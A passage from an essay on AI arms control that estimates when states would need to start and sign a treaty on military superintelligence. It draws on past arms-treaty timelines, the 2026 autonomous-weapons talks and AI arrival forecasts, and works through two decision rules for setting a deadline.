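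| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1969 | 1971 | 1975 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1980 | 1992 | 1997 | 12.5 | 4.6 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1954 | 1994 | 1996 | Never | 2.6 | 30 so far |

The median time from the start of talks to an agreed text was 2.4 years, and the median time from agreed text to entry into force was 3.3 years. The median for the whole process, calculated separately, was 4.5 years.

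Getting governments to start formal talks took longer than the talks themselves. The median wait between the first proposal and formal talks was eight years, and the median time from first proposal to entry into force was twelve. The proposal dates are partly a matter of judgement. The date used for the nuclear ban is 1997, when Costa Rica circulated a model treaty at the UN, but people had been calling for abolition since 1946.

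These seven cases also make agreeing a treaty look easier than it is, because all of them at least produced a text. In 1995 states agreed on a mandate to negotiate a ban on making material for nuclear bombs, and thirty years later the negotiations hadn't started. Talks on adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention also began in 1995 and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

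### What separates fast treaties from slow ones

Much of the difference in negotiating time comes from inspections. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to settle how foreign inspectors could enter private chemical plants, sometimes at short notice, and for years the Soviet Union wouldn't accept intrusive checks. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, which is a large part of why it took less than three years to agree. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. A treaty on military superintelligence could also be agreed quickly if it left out inspections, but it could be just as easy to cheat on.

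Agreement between the strongest states matters about as much. The Outer Space Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty moved quickly once the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted them. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons moved even faster, but only because the states with nuclear weapons stayed out of the negotiations, and none of them has joined since.

The rule for entry into force can stall a treaty that was negotiated quickly. The nuclear weapons ban needed ratification by any 50 states. The nuclear test ban needs ratification by all 44 states it names, and the United States and China have never ratified it. Russia did, then withdrew its ratification in 2023. A rule that strict would let any one of the leading AI countries block a superintelligence treaty, while a looser rule would have the same weakness as Carayannis and Draper's threshold of 40 ratifications.

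Two of the seven treaties banned a weapon before armies relied on it, and they are the most encouraging precedents for a superintelligence treaty. Nobody had stationed nuclear weapons in orbit when states agreed to ban them there in 1966. Blinding lasers were closer to use when a protocol banned them in 1995. A Chinese company was already marketing one, and the US Army was developing its own.

But the great powers gave up little under either ban. Missiles on the ground could already deliver nuclear warheads more reliably than satellites could, and the laser protocol still let armies use lasers to measure distance and guide bombs. States may refuse to renew a ban if the weapon turns out to be useful. In 1899 they agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, aircraft had begun to fly, and France, Germany and Russia declined to sign.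 Superintelligence is much more like aircraft in 1907 than like bombs in orbit, because its military value is the reason anyone wants a treaty.

### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The closest thing to a test case for military AI is the attempt to regulate autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. This attempt has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. The blinding lasers protocol is also part of the CCW.

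*Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*, by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), covers the talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) up to 2023. States decided in 2013 to discuss the subject, after a UN expert on unlawful killings had reported on it. They held informal meetings each year from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a group of government experts. The group affirmed ten guiding principles in 2018 and identified an eleventh in 2019. In 2021 it met for twenty days but adopted no substantive report.

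By 2023 the experts had come to agree that nobody may use an autonomous weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. This added little after ten years, because breaking those laws was already illegal. But the experts hadn't met for long, with the sessions listed from 2017 to 2023 totaling 62 days, or about nine a year. The states that wrote the nuclear ban needed about four weeks of meetings, all in 2017.

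In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Mirjana Spoljaric, tried to speed up negotiations with the 2026 deadline. Their *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President* asks for a binding treaty that would prohibit weapons with unpredictable effects, including any controlled by machine learning, and restrict where and when armies could use the rest, and against what targets.

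For 2026, states gave the expert group ten days, in March and around the start of September, to work on "elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. They did not start negotiating, and the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group warned in March that technology would overtake them if they waited.

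On 25 August 2026 Guterres and Spoljaric repeated their appeal, as Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) reported. In 2023 they had called for negotiations to be finished by 2026. In the new text, which the ICRC published, they called for negotiations to begin and named no year for finishing them.

In early September the expert group agreed on a non-binding draft text, which The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) called a breakthrough. More than 70 states declared themselves ready to start negotiating in November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). There was also a conference with the power to launch negotiations.

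### The conference of November 2026

That conference, the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, met in Geneva from 16 November until after four in the morning on the 21st. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text shrank. Magnus Løvold openly supports a treaty, but news agencies confirm the main points.

Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority nevertheless backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to do it in one year. By Thursday evening, all the key words were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text they haven't agreed on. On Friday somebody proposed a "framework protocol", but nobody seemed able to explain what that meant. Supporters of a treaty then gradually gave way, and by two in the morning the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that might or might not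 be binding.

Russia reportedly objected even to the word "negotiate". It was replaced with "elaborate", and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, confirmed the change of verb in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) but didn't name the countries that had asked for it.

The resulting mandate gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it is binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents.

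About 100 countries took the opposite position. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST describes these states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, which is a weaker commitment.

Thöni called the outcome a significant achievement, given how divided the world is. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are fair, since the talks are continuing but states missed the 2026 deadline.

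If everything goes well, states will agree on a binding text at the end of 2028. After the median wait of 3.3 years, it would enter into force in the spring of 2032, eighteen years after the first meeting. The treaty would cover weapons that armies already use in some form and that are much easier to describe than a superintelligence.

### What the missed deadline shows

The 2026 deadline allowed more than two years for negotiations, which wasn't unreasonable given that most of the treaties in the table took less than three. It failed because negotiations never began, and setting a deadline doesn't prevent a state with the power to block negotiations from doing so.

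Campaigners blame the consensus rule, which gives every member a veto. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, calls the agreement empty and urges states to take the issue elsewhere. But the same convention agreed to ban blinding lasers in under two years under the same rule. Shortly before the 1995 conference, the Pentagon had changed its policy and come out against such weapons, so the United States had no reason to use its veto.

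Deadlines have worked in other cases. In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the five recognised nuclear powers, promised to finish the nuclear test ban treaty by the end of 1996. The nuclear powers accepted that deadline themselves, in return for making the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. India later blocked consensus in Geneva, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996.

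The treaty banning anti-personnel mines also met its deadline. In October 1996, after the CCW had failed to agree on a ban, Canada's foreign minister invited every willing government to come back and sign one by the end of 1997. They did, but the United States, Russia and China did not sign. Willing states could agree a treaty on autonomous weapons in the same way, and Farge reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to consider it.

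So a deadline seems to help when the powerful states have accepted it, or when the other states can do without them. Neither condition held for Guterres and Spoljaric in 2023. A treaty on military superintelligence can't do without the few countries able to build such a system, so Washington and Beijing would have to set the deadline for themselves. No government has proposed 2045.

### Military AI diplomacy in late 2026

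Outside the CCW, diplomats have set up several new forums but no treaty talks. The Geneva-based UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) opened a centre on AI, peace and security in the summer of 2026. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that the centre's money comes from all five major nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. In October the centre announced a forum on military AI, voluntary guidelines for companies, and work on the misuse of AI by armed groups.

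UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do. Still, getting five rival governments to fund the same centre is an achievement, and states could later use the forum to prepare for negotiations. Geiss also pointed to a September proposal for the United States and China to warn each other about AI dangers that threaten national security. That would be useful because it would give officials at least a channel for discussing harder subjects.

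The Security Council has also taken up the subject. Spoljaric told a debate there on 24 November that no weapon should put the conduct of war beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It isn't a treaty, and no other government took part. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and lists Anthropic and Nvidia as the other companies at the meeting.

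*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the companies promised internal safety controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. The promises are voluntary, and the accord creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering whether to make the promises binding.

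In *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (2026), the columnist Faran Mahmood complains that the accord doesn't cover autonomous weapons. Its audits are supposed to catch dangers from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, so it does cover some misuse of AI as a weapon. But it doesn't limit what a government may do with a company's model. Even if the United States made all of it binding, the accord would not restrain the US military, let alone China's.

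### Why the treaty may have to come first

Verification alone is a reason to start early. After signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, governments spent more than four years setting up an inspectorate, hiring and training its staff and agreeing on its procedures. The first inspections took place in mid-1997.

Preparations for the test ban took even longer. Scientists from several countries began designing a worldwide network of earthquake sensors in 1976, twenty years before the treaty. The network that grew out of their work is still roughly a tenth short of its planned size, but it detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, so a verification system can be useful before it is complete.

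Seismometers can detect a large nuclear test from other continents. Training a superintelligence would produce no comparable signal, and from outside it would look like any other work at a large data centre. Inspectors would have to locate the advanced chips and determine what they are computing, preferably without learning the company's secrets. No arms control body has ever done this. A lead time of four or five years, like that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, therefore seems a sensible guess, but it could easily be too short.

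One good reason to think the lead time could be shorter is New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia began negotiating it in the spring of 2009, signed it a year later and were carrying out intrusive inspections of each other's bases by April 2011, about two years after talks began. They could move this fast because only two countries were involved and they had inspected each other under an earlier treaty since the 1990s. The United States and China have no such experience, but they could gain some by testing inspection methods before they agree on a treaty.

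Military use of civilian AI makes late action even harder. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and their models are versions of those office workers use. Diplomats could see blinding lasers coming because somebody had to design the weapon, test it and offer it for sale, but a general-purpose model may not go through any such stage before it is used as a weapon.

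Geiss describes a milder, present-day version of this problem. AI is spreading through early warning, intelligence gathering and reconnaissance, and he finds it hard to identify the point at which people would lose control. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Arms Control Today, 2026) presents an initiative based on the same worry, that choices made about AI now will limit what anyone can do later.

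### Does a lead make a treaty less likely?

A country that is clearly winning a race to superintelligence has less reason to stop. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose winning is worth 100 points to a country, losing is worth nothing, and a treaty that both sides keep is worth 60 points to each.

- With a 50% chance of winning, a country can expect 50 points from racing, so it prefers the treaty.
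- With a 90% chance, it can expect 90 points, so it prefers to race.
- If it also believes there is a 40% chance that the race ends in disaster for everybody, its 90 points fall to 54, and it prefers the treaty again.

Early in the race, when nobody knows who will win, both sides have a reason to sign a treaty, but they may doubt that the danger is real. Later the danger may be obvious, but one side may be far ahead and have less reason to sign. A treaty is most likely if both sides come to fear disaster before either gets far ahead.

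Mahmood thinks the most important factor is whether one country is ahead. He argues that past arms control succeeded between equals, and that the United States and the Soviet Union capped their arsenals at identical levels because neither could expect to win. He allows one exception, for a country that accepts a bad deal because it has concluded that it can't win. He says no leading country has ever given up its strategic advantage in a critical technology through an arms control agreement.

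Mahmood cites estimates that American AI laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and that China makes about 4% as much AI computing power as the United States. He reports that US policymakers want to extend the lead to as much as two years before negotiating, because they hope Beijing would then accept a deal quickly for fear of a worse one later.

His history is mostly right about the nuclear treaties between the two superpowers, but not about arms control in general. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is openly unequal, since it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tons of battleship for every five that the United States and Britain each kept. The United States could have outbuilt everyone but settled for equality with Britain.

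Biological weapons are another exception. President Nixon shut down the American programme in 1969, when it was among the most advanced in the world. His advisers argued, among other things, that these weapons could become a cheap way for poor countries to threaten rich ones. A country in the lead may therefore sign a treaty if the technology is likely to spread and help its rivals. This could apply to superintelligence if other countries can copy it soon after it first appears.

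The Baruch Plan of 1946 supports Mahmood better. Only the United States had the atomic bomb, and it offered to give up its bombs only after international controls were working. The Soviet Union refused because it would have had to stop its own project while the Americans still had bombs. China could have the same objection to talks with the United States after the Americans had spent two years deliberately pulling ahead. It would also have little reason to believe that the United States would accept less than victory when it was close to winning.

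If Demis Hassabis is right that AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2029, the plan to spend the next year or two extending the lead would use up most of the time left for negotiating.

### Do states need a crisis?

Another objection is that governments rarely agree on serious limits until something has frightened them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Talks on chemical weapons had gone on for years before Iraq gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, and negotiators agreed the final text four years later. On this view, a treaty on superintelligence will have to wait for an AI disaster, and setting a date for it is a waste of effort.

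These cases show that a crisis can push governments to finish a treaty, but they also support starting early, because governments can't develop and test an inspection method overnight. Diplomats in Moscow settled the 1963 test ban treaty in less than two weeks because they and their scientists had been working on one since 1958. Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had a long draft well before the 1988 chemical attack on Halabja.

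It's also risky to count on a crisis to prompt an agreement. A crisis involving an actual superintelligence might leave nobody able to sign a treaty, and a smaller one might not change anything. Armies have used increasingly autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and the conference in November still couldn't agree to negotiate.

### Counting back from 2045

The next table uses the treaty record to estimate roughly when formal talks would have to begin for 2045 and for two earlier arrival dates. These are 2033, the date by which forecasters on Metaculus gave AGI an even chance of arriving, and 2029, the later of Hassabis's two years. For the two earlier dates, the treaty has to work by the end of the previous year, 2032 or 2028, which fits a ban that covers AGI weapons.

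| The treaty has to work by | At the pace of the Outer Space Treaty (1.3 years) | At the median pace (4.5 years) | At the pace of the Chemical Weapons Convention (17 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2045 | Autumn 2044 | Mid-2041 | Late 2028 |
| End of 2032, for AGI in 2033 | Autumn 2031 | Mid-2028 | Late 2015 |
| End of 2028, for AGI in 2029 | Autumn 2027 | Mid-2024 | Late 2011 |

The right-hand column deserves the most weight, because the Chemical Weapons Convention is the only one of the seven that came into force with a new inspectorate. The autonomous weapons talks give almost the same figure, since even their best case takes eighteen years. At that pace, states that want a treaty with real inspections working by the end of 2045 would have to begin around the start of 2028, which is only a year or two away.

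The median pace allows more time, but the dates in that column are for the start of formal talks, which typically came eight years after a first proposal. For a treaty to work by the end of 2045, governments would therefore need a first proposal by 2033 and formal talks by 2041. If AGI arrives in 2033, the first proposal would have been needed by 2020.

If the technology arrives in 2033, there are six years left from the end of 2026. Five of the seven treaties took less time than that to go from formal talks to entry into force. Three of those five had no inspectors, and the other two, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the nuclear ban, relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had existed since 1957. If the technology arrives in 2029, there are only two years left, and only the Outer Space Treaty was that quick.

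## Can a deadline be calculated from an uncertain arrival date?

A deadline can be calculated only after someone has chosen a forecast, a lead time and an acceptable risk. Suppose states sign the treaty at the end of year D and it starts to work L years later, where L is the lead time. If F(t) is the probability that military superintelligence exists by the end of year t, the chance that the treaty comes too late is F(D + L).

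If the deadline is a forecaster's median arrival date, a treaty that starts to work on that date has about a 50% chance of being too late, and the chance is higher if states only sign it then. In the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord splits Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 by US presidential term: a 28% chance that AI matches top experts during the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. The median is 2030. If states signed at the end of 2030 and the treaty took two more years to start working, the chance of being too late would be 28% + 35%, or 63%.

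### Rule one: fix the risk first

Decide what chance of being too late is tolerable, call it e, and solve

F(D + L) = e.

In other words, find the year in which the forecast reaches e and subtract the lead time.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that can illustrate the calculation. The survey didn't cover military superintelligence, so high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has to stand in for it. The researchers surveyed gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points rises by two percentage points a year and reaches 46% by 2045. If a treaty takes two years to start working after it is signed, one signed in 2045 starts working in 2047 and has a 50% chance of being too late. Someone who tolerates a 10% risk needs the treaty to work by 2027, so it would have to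 be signed by 2025.

A two-year lead time is optimistic because the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years, so the next table also shows a lead time of five years. It adds Ord's own forecast, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% range from three to 100 years, and the forecasts of superforecasters from the 2022 tournament. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that they gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, and a 20.5% chance by 2050. The last row is an imaginary sceptic who gives military superintelligence a 10% chance by 2045.

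| Forecast | What has to arrive | Year F reaches 10% | Latest signature, L = 2 | Latest signature, L = 5 | Risk if signed in 2045, L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | HLMI | 2027 | 2025 | 2022 | 50% |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI that matches top experts | 2027 | 2025 | 2022 | 76–90% |
| Ord, 2026 | AI able to take over the world if it were hostile | 2029 | 2027 | 2024 | Over 50% |
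| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AGI for office work | About 2033 | About 2031 | About 2028 | About 35% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (history) | Bostrom affirms AGI | About 2039 | About 2037 | About 2034 | About 18% |
| Imaginary sceptic | Military superintelligence | 2045 | 2043 | 2040 | Just over 10% |

(Entries marked "about" come from straight lines between the published points. For the institute's experts, the line starts from zero in spring 2026.)

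The first two rows give the same deadline although their medians are 17 years apart, because with a tolerance of 10% the deadline depends only on the early end of the forecast. Two people can therefore disagree about whether AGI is more likely in 2030 or 2047 and still agree that a treaty must be signed by the same date, before 2045.

If the deadline has already passed, no date still available keeps the risk down to the chosen level. A treaty can still be worthwhile, and the best remaining date is the earliest one. But the survey figures are three years old, and machines still can't do every task, so part of the risk the researchers saw has passed without harm. If the probability rises in a straight line from the survey to 2027, the chance of HLMI before the end of 2026 was about 7.5%. If we remove that portion and scale up the rest, the chance of HLMI from now on reaches 10% in the spring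 of 2031, and the deadline for signing moves to the spring of 2029. However, progress over those three years led many people to shorten their forecasts, so researchers answering today might well not grant the extra four years. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues on 10 November 2026, gives at least a 35% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, and on that forecast no treaty could meet a 10% tolerance.

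The choice between AGI and superintelligence as the stand-in affects the deadline most. The same researchers expected a slow takeoff, and their answers imply only about a 10% chance of superintelligence before 2045. If the treaty bans superintelligence but not AGI, rule one with a two-year lead time gives a deadline in the early 2040s instead of 2025. This is by far the most favorable result for the 2045 proposal, but it depends entirely on a takeoff lasting decades. If superintelligence follows AGI within a year or two, the deadline moves back to the 2020s.

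### Rule two: weigh one more year of waiting

The first rule leaves out a treaty's drawbacks and whether it would work. A second rule includes both by comparing starting a treaty now with starting it a year later.

Having the treaty for that extra year costs h. In return, there is a probability p that military superintelligence would arrive during the year, given that it hasn't arrived already. If it does, the treaty has a chance q of working and so of averting a loss K. Waiting is worth it only if

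h > q × K × p.

K is the hardest of these to estimate. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) provides a scale. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. The median respondent to the 2023 survey gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. On Jones's scale, that risk is equivalent to losing about five years' GDP.

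If K is five years' GDP, p is 2% (roughly the survey's yearly figure) and q is 10%, then q × K × p is 1% of a year's GDP. A treaty is worth having now if it costs less than that; otherwise, it's worth waiting.

The following table shows, for different values of q and p, the highest yearly cost, as a share of GDP, at which signing now is still better than waiting.

| Chance that the treaty works (q) | Sceptic, p = 0.5% | 2023 survey, p = 2% | Kokotajlo for 2029–2032, p = 15% |
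|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.25% | 5% | 37.5% |
| 10% | 0.25% | 1% | 7.5% |
| 1% | 0.025% | 0.1% | 0.75% |

The sceptic's case for waiting is weaker under this rule than under rule one. Even if the treaty has only a 10% chance of working, the sceptic should want it now unless it costs more than 0.25% of world GDP a year, or about $300 billion. A low yearly risk doesn't by itself justify waiting if the loss would be enormous.

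Governments don't always value lives as highly as Jones's scale implies. He estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At that rate, K would be about two thirds of a year's GDP, and every figure in the table would be divided by 7.5. In the published version of the paper, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases he models, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. This finding supports a large effort to reduce AI risk, but not necessarily a treaty.

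### How much would the treaty cost?

The yearly cost h depends mostly on what the treaty bans. A ban on military use alone would need inspectors and some intrusion into data centres. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, has a regular budget of around half a billion dollars, less than a thousandth of 1% of world GDP. AI inspections could cost a hundred times as much and still be cheap by the standards of the table.

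A ban on all superintelligence could cost far more, because it would also hold back medicine and economic growth. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die unless technology prevents it. Considering only people who already exist, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence could prevent all those deaths, each year of delay would cost about 75% of a year's GDP on Jones's scale, twice the highest figure in the table.

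But a treaty causes that loss only in years when superintelligence would otherwise exist. If nobody could have built it before 2040, a ban in 2030 would cause no deaths before then. Bostrom's argument therefore mainly reduces K, since the treaty would prevent a cure as well as a catastrophe. If the cure outweighs the catastrophe, K is negative and no broad ban is justified under the rule at any date. Bostrom's argument hardly affects a ban on military use, which would still allow the medical research.

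The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's position abhorrent in the present circumstances. He is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom counts, and he doesn't want the surgery. In *Full speed ahead*, he mentions that he is 58 and that the race to superintelligence affects his chances of reaching 65.

### What rule two leaves out

Rule two treats catastrophe as a single event and assumes that a treaty available this year will still be available next year. It also holds q constant, but q could rise as engineers learn how to inspect data centres, or fall as one country pulls ahead and loses interest in a deal.

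If h, q, K and p stay the same from year to year, the rule always gives the same answer, either "sign now" or "never sign". It can give a later date, such as 2045, only if something is going to change by then. For example, the yearly risk might rise, or the treaty might become less burdensome or more likely to work. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the yearly risk falls, which weakens the case for a late treaty. If AI that matches top experts hasn't arrived by January 2029, the chance of its arrival is about 15% a year over the following four years and about 10% a year over the four after that. A government that waited until 2045 would have no treaty in the most dangerous years.

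### Nobody knows F

Both rules need a probability for each year, and critics can fairly object that nobody has one worth using. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and concludes that none seems especially reliable. In the 2023 survey, changing only the wording of the question moved the median forecast for HLMI from 2040 to 2057.

Across Grace's three surveys, the median forecast moved by fourteen years, but the 10% date stayed between 2025 and 2029. With a two-year lead time and a 10% tolerance, the deadline for signing would therefore have stayed between 2023 and 2027. This stability is somewhat reassuring, although the researchers may simply give a small number of years when asked about a small chance.

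A single curve may also misrepresent the danger. At a meeting reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), policymakers and security experts broadly agreed that the dangers grow as systems get better at reasoning, planning and acting alone, and don't depend on one milestone. One could draw a separate curve for each dangerous ability and take the earliest deadline, but that would require several uncertain forecasts instead of one.

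Analysts face deep uncertainty when they can't agree on the probabilities, or even on which model to use. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends using many models at once, learning along the way and looking for robust solutions, which do tolerably well across very different futures. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* describes one such method, robust decision making. Analysts generate thousands of scenarios instead of picking the likeliest few, then look for a policy that copes with almost all of them, partly by adapting as events unfold.

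A very small version of this needs no F at all. Suppose states can sign either at the end of 2028 or at the end of 2045, with a lead time of two years, a q of 10%, a K of five years' GDP and an h of 1% of GDP:

- If superintelligence arrives between 2031 and 2047, the late treaty misses it. The expected loss is 10% of five years' GDP, or half a year's GDP.
- If superintelligence arrives after 2047, or never, the early treaty was in force for 17 years longer than necessary. The waste is 17% of a year's GDP.

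The worst outcome of signing early is about a third as bad as the worst outcome of signing late. The order reverses if the treaty costs more than about 3% of GDP a year, or if K is the much smaller figure implied by pandemic spending. Signing early does better under nearly any assumption if the treaty is a cheap ban on military use, but the two options are much closer if it is an expensive ban on all superintelligence.

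*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a podcast interview, includes choosing the plan with the smallest regret in a list of mistakes. This method gives a far-fetched scenario as much weight as a likely one. Here, though, the scenario that hurts the late treaty isn't far-fetched, since the forecasts in the first table put the probability of arrival by 2047 between just over 10% and 90%.

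Ord also warns against two ways of misusing uncertainty. A minister might pick whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Or the government might wait for experts to agree, which they probably won't until the technology is almost here. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) similarly advises US security planners to be ready to adapt whichever view of AI turns out to be right.

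### The treaty changes the forecast

Another objection is that the calculation is circular. The deadline depends on when superintelligence will arrive, but a treaty is supposed to change that date.

Most forecasters don't say whether they assume governments will step in, so their dates may already include some chance of it. Using a forecast that assumes no treaty avoids this problem, and the AI Futures Project now makes its forecasts on that assumption. Until August 2026, its documents implied that its forecasts allowed for government slowdowns, while some of its forecasters were assuming there would be none.

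A treaty's deadline shouldn't be calculated from an arrival date that assumes the treaty has already been signed. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the project's scenario for a slower path, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway AI self-improvement. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, superintelligence then arrives in 2040 instead of within the next few years. Subtracting a two-year lead time from 2040 would suggest that the treaty can wait until 2038, but superintelligence arrives as late as 2040 only because the two countries signed early. The same problem applies to the length of takeoff. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that its measures would spread development over perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year", so the longer takeoff can't justify delaying the agreement that produces it.

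Announcing a deadline can also make the technology arrive sooner. In the autumn of 1958, the United States carried out 37 nuclear tests in about seven weeks, finishing just before a moratorium began. A state that expects a ban on military superintelligence in 2045 has a reason to finish its project in 2044, so F may be higher with a distant deadline than with none. No published forecast includes this effect.

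### Writing the rules too early

In 1980 David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to control early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are obvious, control has become slow and expensive. Chesterman (2023) applies the dilemma to AI law and concludes that the question is when to regulate, not whether.

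Recent AI laws show that regulating too early is a real risk. China wrote rules for AI-generated media just before chatbots took off, and Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation* describes how the technology made even their terminology obsolete. Regulators had to respond again within a year. Leicht's *A Moving Target* cites the European Union's AI Act as another warning. Its first draft classified AI systems mainly by use, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. Yet Leicht is glad that a proposed American moratorium on AI regulation failed, because AI might require urgent action at any point.

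A treaty drafted in 2028 could have the same kind of flaw. For instance, it might limit the size of training runs just before someone finds a way to build superintelligence with a small run.

Rule two can accommodate this objection. Suppose the text can never change, a treaty written today has a 10% chance of working, and the arrival risk is 2% a year. Waiting a year gives up 10% of 2%, or 0.2% of K. If superintelligence is likely to arrive eventually without a working treaty, a year of learning that raises q from 10% to 10.3% makes up for that loss. On these numbers, negotiators who are still learning quickly should wait. If the arrival risk is 15% a year, a year's wait has to raise q by almost two percentage points, which is a large gain for one year.

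But states can update a treaty after signing it. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, even one its drafters had never heard of, and keeps a separate list of chemicals for inspectors to monitor. In 2019, the year after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, the parties added Novichoks to the list without negotiating a new treaty. If a superintelligence treaty worked the same way, states could sign it first and update it as they learned more, which would remove most of the benefit of waiting. Any single member might still be able to block changes, so the amendment rule would matter nearly as much as the original text.

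### Why climate policy has a date

The target of net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050 is the best-known example of a distant deadline that scientists actually calculated. It comes from the 2018 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change on warming of 1.5°C, and a simplified version takes three steps:

1. Governments choose a limit. In the Paris Agreement they undertook to try to keep warming to 1.5°C.
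2. Warming rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide ever emitted, so the limit implies a budget. For an even chance of staying within it, the world could emit about 580 billion tonnes from the start of 2018.
3. The world was emitting about 42 billion tonnes a year. If that falls steadily to zero, the average is 21 billion, and the budget lasts about 28 years, until roughly 2045. If emissions fall faster at first, they can reach zero around 2050.

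Like rule one, the calculation includes a tolerated risk. For a two-in-three chance of success, the budget is only 420 billion tonnes, which gives a deadline of 2038.

AI forecasting has no equivalent of the second step. Computing power is the obvious candidate for a budget, but nobody knows how much a superintelligence would require. Ajeya Cotra's estimates for transformative AI spanned 17 orders of magnitude, while the two carbon budgets differ by less than a factor of 1.5. The AI Futures Project now considers it "increasingly fraught" to treat training compute as a single number that determines what an AI can do. The length of task an AI can handle is no better a threshold, because the group isn't sure that any finite length corresponds to a fully automated programmer.

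Nor is 2050 a date for signing anything. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, 35 years before emissions were supposed to reach zero.

### What would make 2045 the right date?

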